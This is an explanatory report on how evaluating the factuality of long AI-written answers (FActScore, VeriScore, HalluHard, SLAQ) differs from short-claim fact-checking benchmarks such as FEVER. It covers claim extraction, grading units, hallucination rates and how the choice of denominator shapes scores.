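# How evaluating the factuality of long AI-written text differs from short-claim fact-checking benchmarks

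## What a short-claim benchmark tests and what a long-form evaluation tests

Factuality evaluation measures how far the statements in a text agree with a trusted body of evidence. Research on it grew out of automated fact-checking, in which a program reads a claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict. To compare such programs, researchers built short-claim benchmarks, which are datasets of single, brief claims with the correct verdict for each. The best known is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), from 2018. Large language models later began writing whole paragraphs and pages, and their developers and users want to know how much of that text is right. Long-form evaluation measures this for free-form answers of a paragraph or more. One widely used method, FActScore, dates from 2023.

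Both kinds of test involve judging claims against evidence, but a FEVER score measures how well a program checks facts, while a FActScore measures how factually accurate a model's writing is. Much of what makes long-form evaluation hard follows from this difference.

In this report, a claim is a statement that someone can judge against evidence. The knowledge source is the text that supplies the evidence, such as Wikipedia or a set of web search results. A verifier is the model or person that judges one claim. A response is the whole text that a model writes for one prompt. An evaluator is the procedure that extracts claims from a response, retrieves evidence, verifies the claims and scores the response.

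### FEVER: fixed claims with stored answers

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) produced 185,445 claims in two stages. In the writing stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each containing a single piece of information. The annotator had to name the subject instead of using a pronoun, and to avoid hedges such as "might be". Because plain paraphrases would have been trivial to check, annotators also saw a "dictionary" with the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. For example, an annotator given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China could write that India has a land border with the world's most populous country. Claims averaged 9.4 tokens, or roughly nine words.

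Annotators then altered the claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
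| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

If the original claim is true, rephrasing it or making it more general keeps it true, and negating it makes it false. After any of the other three alterations, the new claim could be true or false, so someone has to look it up, as with the claim that Obama visited France.

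In the labelling stage, annotators who knew which Wikipedia page a claim was based on, but not which sentence, labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two verdicts, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified their choice. The verdicts describe what Wikipedia shows. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting.

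For example, the dataset includes the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Supporting it requires both a sentence from the page about the 1992 riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and a sentence from the county's own page, which gives its rank by population. Only 16.82% of claims need several sentences combined, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page.

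The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" was harder to draw. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators not to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, since people can hold two citizenships. Yet *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces a claim from the dataset that the character Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. The dataset marks it as refuted because a sentence places her in American ones, though a character could presumably appear in both. The stored answer to such a claim is partly a convention, which a checker has to learn to score well.

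Several checks measured the quality of the stored answers. Annotators flagged 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered.", and Thorne and colleagues excluded them. Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels. The marked evidence was weaker because annotators missed many relevant sentences. For a 1% sample of the data, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia with no time limit. Compared with what they found, the ordinary annotators' evidence had a precision of 95.42% but a recall of 72.36%, which means that most of the sentences they marked were good but they missed more than a quarter of those they could have marked.

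In FEVER's scoring, a correct verdict of "supported" or "refuted" counts only if the system also returns a complete set of correct evidence sentences. A verdict of "not enough information" needs no evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an account of the first open competition on the dataset, reports this FEVER score beside label accuracy, which ignores the evidence. The test set has equal numbers of the three verdicts, so a program that always answers "not enough information" gets 33.33% on either measure.

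The first baseline did worse than that. Thorne and colleagues built a pipeline that retrieved five Wikipedia pages by word overlap, picked five sentences from them and passed these to a classifier. It reached 31.87% with the evidence rule and 50.91% without it. Retrieval was the main problem. The same classifier labelled 80.82% of development claims correctly when given the annotators' own sentences. In a sample of 961 of the pipeline's failures, the retrieval steps had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases. In 21.85% of the sample, the pipeline had found evidence that the annotators had missed, so these cases were not really failures.

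The competition revealed more gaps of the same kind. Volunteers re-examined evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims on which at least one system had failed. They found 308 new sets of evidence and 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that should have been labelled "supported" or "refuted". Because the claims were not a random sample, these counts are weak evidence about the dataset as a whole, but they do show that a more thorough search can overturn a stored answer.

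### Where FEVER stands now

The best of the 23 teams in 2018 had a FEVER score of 64.21%. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) raised this to 77.70%, with a label accuracy of 80.24%, beating every earlier entry on the hidden test set. The gain came mainly from tuning each part of a standard pipeline, and the largest classifier had about 900 million parameters. That is tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could reach.

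*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher accuracy on FEVER, 95.2%, for its verifier. This result isn't comparable to the 80.24% figure because the paper made the task easier by merging the "refuted" and "not enough information" classes, and because one of the verifier's two models had FEVER in its training data.

Researchers have built harder short-claim benchmarks. A claim in *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) may need evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles. SciFact, from *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), pairs about 1,400 expert-written scientific claims with abstracts of research papers. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), AVeriTeC uses real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, stores the evidence as questions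 and answers, and adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

All of these keep the basic FEVER arrangement. Because each benchmark stores evidence as well as labels, a researcher can give a system the correct evidence and measure how its accuracy changes. When Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, so retrieval was still the main bottleneck. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, made the reverse comparison with a small open model on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial sequel FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. When they replaced small stores of pre-selected evidence with the full source collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

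Stored evidence also let Pavlíček and colleagues see errors unrelated to search. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the annotated sentence that contradicts this, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". An automatic consistency rule found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues could trace the failure to the mismatch between reasoning and verdict only because they knew in advance which sentence mattered and what the answer should have been.

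Some of the stored labels in these benchmarks are wrong or ambiguous. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 verification benchmarks, including HoVer and SciFact but not FEVER. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. These are probably underestimates, because people inspected only the examples that automatic checks had flagged. Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples moved one specialised verifier from second place to fifth among the nine ranked. A difference of a few points between verifiers may therefore be due to flawed labels as much as to the verifiers' accuracy.

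### FActScore: new claims with every response

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) started *FActScore* with AI-written biographies rather than a list of claims. They chose 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, spread across nationalities and degrees of fame, and asked three systems to "Tell me a bio of" each. Two of the systems, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, were OpenAI language models answering from memory. The third, PerplexityAI, combined a language model with a search engine. Min and colleagues picked biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well without contradicting itself much.

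Human annotators then broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT produced a draft split, and the annotators revised it where they disagreed. Splitting a text into claims to judge separately is called decomposition. Min and colleagues considered the sentence too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If a text passes only when every part is supported, a biography with one wrong date gets the same score of zero as one that is entirely invented.

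A different group of paid annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, compared each atomic fact with English Wikipedia. They marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A sentence from a biography of Ylona Garcia shows how this goes. The sentence lists television programmes in which she has appeared, and it yields eight atomic facts, slightly reworded here:

| Atomic fact | Verdict |
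|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes. | Supported |
| She has appeared in *ASAP*. | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party". | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme. | Supported |
| She was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*. | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television programme. | Irrelevant |
| She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. | Not supported |
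| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme. | Irrelevant |

The two irrelevant facts may well be correct, but they don't belong in her biography unless she appeared in the programmes. The published totals imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so this sentence on its own would score four out of eight.

A model's score is its factual precision, the share of atomic facts in a response that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered. Min and colleagues did not measure factual recall, the share of the facts a response should contain that it does contain. The three systems scored as follows.

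| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Atomic facts per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Factual precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These models are long out of date, and their scores are now of interest for what they show about the method. PerplexityAI's score is the most surprising of the three, because a system that can search the web could have copied the person's Wikipedia page and scored 100%. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts to find the cause. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the response in 13 cases. Another seven were facts that the relevant page should have mentioned if they were true, but did not. Three were mistakes by the annotators.

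FEVER's labels would separate most of these cases. The 13 look like refuted claims, and several of the others look like claims with not enough information. FActScore, like many later long-form evaluators, labels them all "not supported", so its score does not distinguish a model that contradicts the source from one that adds claims the source doesn't cover. This distinction has become more important with newer models. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims automatically. For OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims were found to be true, 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted them, and only 1.2% were refuted. The 68.4% cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT's 58.3% from 2023, because the prompts and the evaluator differ. Some of the unverifiable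 claims may be true. In 2023, Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found support for three.

Human judgement in the FActScore study was fairly consistent. Where two annotators labelled the same response, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model. About 70% of the disagreements came from facts that are debatable, such as whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page describes him as one, but the metal detector he is known for had existed for decades before he patented his. FEVER's annotators could discard or rewrite an awkward claim, whereas an evaluator of long text has to deal with whatever the model wrote.

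All this labour cost about $4 per response, or some $2,000 for the whole study. That is not prohibitive, but the FActScore labels apply only to particular biographies by three particular models. A new model writes new biographies, which need new labels. By contrast, 23 teams submitted 86 entries against Thorne and colleagues' FEVER labels in a single competition, and researchers are still using those labels in 2026. The need to label each new model's output is why Min and colleagues went on to build an automatic version of FActScore, and why nearly all long-form evaluation since has relied on one model to check another.

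### Testing the checker and testing the writer

FEVER gives every system the same test claims, so a difference in their scores comes from the systems, not the claims. In a long-form evaluation, only the prompts are fixed, and each model writes the claims it is graded on. InstructGPT produced about 26 facts per biography and PerplexityAI about 41. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2% of the prompts, and Min and colleagues presume that this helped its score, since a model can avoid errors by skipping people it has little information about. ChatGPT's factual precision ranged from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, so the choice of prompts also affects the result a great deal. Its factual precision of 58.3% therefore depends on the list of 183 people and the use of Wikipedia as the reference, as well as on the model.

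The checker's role also changes. FEVER tests the checker itself, so getting a claim wrong lowers the checker's own score. A long-form evaluator uses the checker to score another model's text, so the same mistake becomes a measurement error that can raise or lower that model's score.

A made-up example shows why the accuracy of the instrument is not enough to know. Take two verifiers and a benchmark on which half of the claims are supported. Verifier A judges 95% of the supported claims correctly and 95% of the unsupported ones. Verifier B recognises every supported claim but also accepts 10% of the unsupported ones. Both get 95% on the benchmark. Now use them to score two writers:

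| Writer's true factual precision | Measured by verifier A | Measured by verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 86% | 91% |

Verifier A gives the weaker writer exactly the right score, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, but it scores the stronger writer four points too low. Verifier B scores both writers too high, especially the weaker one. The size of the error therefore depends on the writer as well as the verifier, and a benchmark with a fixed mix of labels cannot show how it changes from writer to writer. FEVER's test set has one third of each verdict because its builders discarded claims until the classes were equal, but nobody balances a language model's output this way.

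Short-claim benchmarks are still useful for testing part of a long-form evaluator, and Zhan and colleagues use FEVER this way. Their evaluator breaks down the work of "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports, and the 95.2% is a test of the part that checks claims. They acknowledge that they cannot directly measure how much of the correct evidence their verifier finds for real reports, because nobody has marked that evidence, so they offer the FEVER result as a practical proxy. How good a proxy it is depends on how closely FEVER's claims resemble a model's, and there is some reason to doubt that the resemblance is close. FEVER's false claims are mostly true ones that a person deliberately changed in one of six prescribed ways. Its guidelines also required every claim to name its subject, which rules out claims like "She has appeared in *ASAP*."

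A sentence taken out of its text may be impossible to check, most simply because a pronoun no longer refers to anything. Seo and colleagues had a language model read statements from their 14 benchmarks without the accompanying documents, and on its judgement they discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation.", in which nothing identifies "this". Before a verifier can check such a sentence, someone has to restore the missing information. Rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text is called decontextualisation, and FEVER's annotators did it as they wrote their claims. Thorne and colleagues, who built FEVER, suggested that other researchers might also use the data to train systems that extract short claims from longer encyclopedic text. Extraction was optional for the benchmark, but a long-form evaluator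 has to do it before it can check anything, and it also has to make choices similar to those FEVER's builders had already made.

| | What FEVER fixes in advance | What the long-form evaluator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One sentence with one piece of information | Where one claim ends and the next begins |
| Context | The claim names its subject and stands alone | How much of the surrounding text to write into each claim |
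| Checkability | Annotators removed vague and ambiguous claims | Which statements to skip as opinion, advice or too vague to judge |
| Evidence | Marked sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, as of June 2017 | Which knowledge source to trust, how to search it and when to stop |
| Label | A stored verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information | Who or what gives the verdict, and whether contradicted and unconfirmed claims count alike |
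| Score | The share of correct verdicts, with complete evidence where the verdict needs it | How to combine verdicts across responses of different lengths, and how to treat refusals and missing facts |

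## Whether scores on short questions predict accuracy in long answers

Extracting and checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive. A short-question test is cheaper. Researchers write questions that each have one brief answer, such as a date or a name, store the answers, and count how many questions the model gets right. Such a test scores the model that writes the text, as FActScore does, but checks it against stored answers, as FEVER does. If models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers, evaluators have little reason to check long answers claim by claim.

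### Obscure subjects and late errors

Short tests can detect some of the errors in long text. For example, ChatGPT's factual precision drops when it writes about obscure people, and Min and colleagues saw this decline in all three systems they studied. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in short answers, where accuracy closely tracks how often the subject appears in a model's training data, so a short test with enough obscure subjects would have detected this problem.

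A short-question test might not have shown how little search helped with rare subjects. In the earlier studies, models that could search answered short questions about rare subjects roughly as well as those about common ones. PerplexityAI also had a search engine, yet the factual precision of its biographies fell by half as their subjects became rarer. One plausible reason is that a short question needs only one good passage, while a biography needs a page's worth of material, which a search for an obscure person may not find.

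Facts late in a biography were also less accurate than facts near the start, again in all three systems. Min and colleagues offer two explanations. Biographies tend to open with details such as nationality and profession, which appear often in the training data, so the early facts may be easier. Alternatively, early errors may cause later ones. For example, if a model puts an actor in the wrong film, whatever it adds about the role will probably be wrong too.

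Biographies alone can't show whether models make more errors in later facts because those facts are harder or because earlier errors spread, since models tend to put the best-known facts first. If the facts are only harder, a short test with harder questions could measure the same weakness, but isolated questions will miss errors that spread because each question gives the model a fresh start.

### The same fact asked alone and in a long answer

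*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests this more directly by asking for the same facts in short and long answers. Its dataset, SLAQ, is based on 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions with reference answers, plus one long question asking for all five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found errors in 77.

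The researchers tested 16 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the short questions one at a time and the long question separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the models' answers with the stored answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Nearly every model was consistent on 73% to 78% of the facts, meaning that it was right both times or wrong both times. These made-up results for 100 facts fall within the reported ranges and show what such consistency amounts to:

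| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 28 | 15 |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10 | 47 |

This model is consistent on 75 of the 100 facts, but it would be consistent on about 52 even if its short and long answers were unrelated. It scores 43% on the short questions and 38% in the long answers, so the short test is a decent guide to its overall accuracy. The short test is a worse guide to individual facts, since the model gets only 28 (65%) of the 43 facts it answers correctly on the short questions right in the long answers. Wrong short answers are more predictive, because the model also gets 82% of those facts wrong in the long answers. This difference depends on the model being weak. All 16 models got more facts wrong both times than right both times, and a model that knew most of the answers could show the reverse.

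Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy in the long answers fell sharply with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. They suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model. But most of the models scored no more than 50% on the short questions overall, so 51.3% for the first fact is suspiciously high. Unless the longer prompt itself helps, the first questions were probably easier than the rest, which is the same confound as in the biographies. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when each is asked alone would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

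Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' evidence that errors spread has a similar weakness, because differences in topic difficulty alone could produce much the same pattern. After four correct facts in a row, the chance of getting the next one right was 57%, up from a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, it was 24%, down from 45%. They read this as momentum, in which successes and errors reinforce themselves. A run of correct answers also suggests that the topic is easy, however. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects any other. Its average is 45%. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably a hard one, and the chance that the next answer is right falls to about 23%. After four right answers, it rises to about 70%.

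A further experiment gives some evidence that models retrieve facts differently in the two formats. In four small Qwen models, the researchers disabled internal components one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers shared more components than when it got the fact right in only one. The average overlap was 0.316 versus 0.272, where 1 means identical sets. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

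The study's largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the paper goes too far in treating consistency of 73% to 78% as an intrinsic property of modern language models. The long answers were also more constrained than typical long-form writing, because the prompt listed the five facts and told the model to provide nothing else. In a real report, the model decides what to include and may add claims that nobody asked about.

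### One kind of long answer may not predict another

A test made of long answers is not necessarily a better guide. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scored 16 models on six long-form tasks, with 50 prompts per task. Its score combines factual precision with a target number of supported claims. The paper compared the tasks' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives each task's tau with the average over all six tasks, along with two models' scores.

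| Task | Tau with the average | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.83 | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| Layperson's explanations (ELI5) | 0.82 | 71.7 | 58.8 |
| Questions on well-documented topics (LongFact) | 0.78 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| History questions (AskHistorians) | 0.73 | 61.4 | 41.2 |
| Continuing a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 0.73 | 70.9 | 52.4 |
| Prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT (ShareGPT) | 0.56 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

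A tau of 0.56 means that the two rankings put about 22% of model pairs in opposite orders. GPT-4o had the best average, but the small Mistral model, which came eleventh on biographies, scored highest on the ShareGPT prompts. Of the six prompt sets, ShareGPT is the closest to everyday use, and the responses to it contain less than half as many verifiable claims per sentence as the biographies do.

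Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because eleven of the models were within about six points of each other on ShareGPT. Length also affects the score, so Mistral's lead may not reflect greater accuracy. However, each task is compared with an average that includes it, which makes all six correlations look stronger than they would against the other five tasks alone. Song and colleagues conclude that a thorough evaluation needs several tasks. A short test on the relevant subject could therefore be more useful than a long-form test on a different one.

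### Current models on short and long tests

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is the short-question test with the most recent results. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The stored answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

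In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise in scores understates the progress.

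*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test of long answers that is hard even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions. Legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines have 250 each, and coding has 200. One question asks the model to discuss how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, including their mechanisms and typical targets. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

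Outside coding, an automatic judge extracts claims with their citations. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, downloads relevant pages and PDFs, and selects the key passages. It then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. One claim passed the first check but failed the second. It cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a popular short-question test, but said that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

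For coding, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it installs, imports or calls anything that does not exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the other three fields and sampled five claims per answer. They report these hallucination rates, in percent:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
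|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Both models are several releases old, so the rates are a poor guide to today's best systems, but they are useful for showing the effect of search. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited sources did not support the content of 29.5% and 51.6% of claims, respectively. Finding a real paper was much easier than describing it correctly, partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A true claim can also fail this test if the model cites the wrong source.

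The follow-up questions give clearer evidence of errors spreading than the SLAQ runs do, because they show the same mistake recurring. In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, though the model might have made those mistakes again anyway. In coding, the rate fell because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. The hallucination rate therefore depends on what the model is asked to write later as well as how much it has already written.

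### Why the rates cannot be subtracted

The difference between a short-test error rate and a HalluHard rate can be a badly misleading measure of how much writing at length increases errors. Fan and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues report results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family that show this.

| Test | Answers | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short | Yes | 95.1% of questions correct |
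| AA-Omniscience, original version | Short | No | 39% of questions correct |
| LongFact | Long | No | About 1% of claims wrong |
| HalluHard | Long | No | 64.8% hallucination rate |

Scores on the two long-form tests differ far more than answer length could plausibly explain. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, whereas HalluHard covers niche details and requires a source for them. Question difficulty and the standard of proof affect the scores so much that the table provides almost no evidence about the effect of format.

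The rates also have different denominators. Suppose a model is asked short questions about 40 hard facts. It gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 10. It then writes ten long answers on the same subjects. These repeat the 20 correct facts and the 10 mistakes, with one mistake in each answer, and leave out the 10 facts it declined to give. They also add 70 easy facts, all correct.

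| The 10 errors as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 40 short questions | 25% |
| The 30 short questions it attempted | 33% |
| The 20 short questions it did not get right | 50% |
| The 100 claims in its long answers | 10% |
| The 10 long answers | 100% |

The model treated every hard fact the same way in short and long answers. It would seem more careful in long answers if we subtracted 10% from 25%, and much less reliable if we compared 25% with 100%.

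Published tests use several of these denominators. Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, this rate was 81% on the original version, which means the model answered about 49% of all questions wrong. HalluHard uses cited claims in three fields and whole responses in coding, and its average mixes the two. SLAQ avoids the problem because both of its scores cover the same list of facts.

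The choice of denominator can also change which model looks better. On the original AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against GPT-5's 81%. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong, so Haiku also had the better net score, about −6 against −10. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5-thinking did better, with a rate of 64.8% against Haiku's 79.5%.

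Haiku did well on the short test by declining questions it could not answer, but it may not do the same in long answers. When Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, the models declined far more often than they did in long answers. Raw accuracy, on which GPT-5 was ahead, would have predicted the long-answer results better here. This comparison covers only two models, and their reasoning settings may have differed between the tests.

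### When a short test is enough

One advantage of short tests is that their builders can remove ambiguity from the questions before testing any model. For example, the AA-Omniscience pipeline changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Grading is also simpler, because each response needs only a single comparison with the stored answer. By contrast, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 evaluating 400 long responses with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. Writing all the questions and answers for SLAQ cost $18.57.

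Scores on short tests are also stable. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is at most half a point on their scale of −100 to 100. Using different questions also makes little difference. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on its public and private questions. This stability makes small improvements easier to detect, but the scores may still not measure what matters to someone who needs accurate reports.

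A short test is enough when the model's job is to give short answers, or when a developer wants to know which facts a model can recall and whether it declines when it can't. It can also screen out weak models with little effort, since the SLAQ results suggest that these models mostly fail on the same facts in long answers. Before using a short test to track progress on long-form writing, a developer would need to check that short-answer and long-answer scores rise and fall together on that task.

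Gemini graded SLAQ's long answers about as reliably as the short ones because it could compare both with stored answers. An evaluator who knows which facts a response should contain can therefore ask for them in one long prompt and still grade the response with little effort. This method doesn't check the response's other claims, which the evaluator would first have to extract from the text.

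## Extracting claims from a long answer

Most long-form evaluators prompt a language model to extract claims from a passage. The prompt has to specify three things that FEVER's annotators decided as they wrote: how much information to put in one claim, which statements to leave out, and how to word each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Different choices can produce very different lists of claims from the same text, and therefore different scores.

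### How finely to split

Min and colleagues rejected the sentence as a unit because many sentences mix supported and unsupported facts. They counted an average of 4.4 atomic facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. They also decided against keeping the sentence as the unit and adding a third label, "partially supported", because the label is subjective and annotators may not agree on when to use it.

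The score depends heavily on the size of the unit being graded. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the same texts claim by claim and sentence by sentence. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's own biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Part of this gap comes from the grading rules, which dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence. The texts had about five claims per sentence, so if errors fell at random, only about 20% of sentences would be free of them. The observed 46% suggests that errors cluster in particular sentences.

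Graders also agree more often about smaller units. When GPT-4o regraded samples of the texts, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of the claims, depending on the model that wrote them, but on only 82% to 85% of the sentences. The choice of unit can also change the size of a finding. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's factual precision dropped by 50% from common to rare subjects when they scored atomic facts, but by 64% when they scored sentences.

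Splitting can also go too far. Song and colleagues give an example from SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which dates from 2024 and reuses FActScore's splitting prompt. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so SAFE counts one statement four times.

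Other statements lose essential information when split. One answer in the same study says Andrew Johnson's impeachment set the precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct and not for political disagreements. The shorter claim "The impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent" leaves out what the precedent was.

Song and colleagues therefore use a larger unit in their evaluator, VeriScore. A verifiable claim describes one event or state, with the details of time, place or identity a reader needs to know which one is meant. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim because it describes one event, although it has three parts that could each be wrong. VeriScore counts the claim as supported only if the evidence supports all three.

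Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *TriQua*. Their method writes a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "France, is located in, Europe". If the fact holds only at a certain time or under certain conditions, the method adds the time or conditions as separate qualifiers. About 44% of the facts it extracted from a set of ChatGPT biographies had at least one qualifier, so such details are common even in simple texts.

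Liu and colleagues compare the units on a short text that places France in Europe and gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. They use RefChecker, an earlier system that writes everything as plain triples, to represent the atomic approach. Suppose a model wrote 2016 instead of 2026, and the verifier catches this error and makes none of its own.

| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Score with the wrong year |
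|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's verifiable claims | France is in Europe; in 2016 its population, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million | 1 of 2 |
| RefChecker's plain triples | France is in Europe; its population is 64.5 million; this figure is from 2016; this figure excludes overseas departments | 3 of 4 |
| TriQua's triples with qualifiers | France is in Europe; its population is 64.5 million, with one qualifier for the year and one for the exclusion | 3 of 4 |

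Liu and colleagues consider VeriScore's result unfair because a correct population figure gets no credit when one detail is wrong. Whether it is unfair depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants the 2016 population gets a wrong number from this sentence, and partial credit would hide that error.

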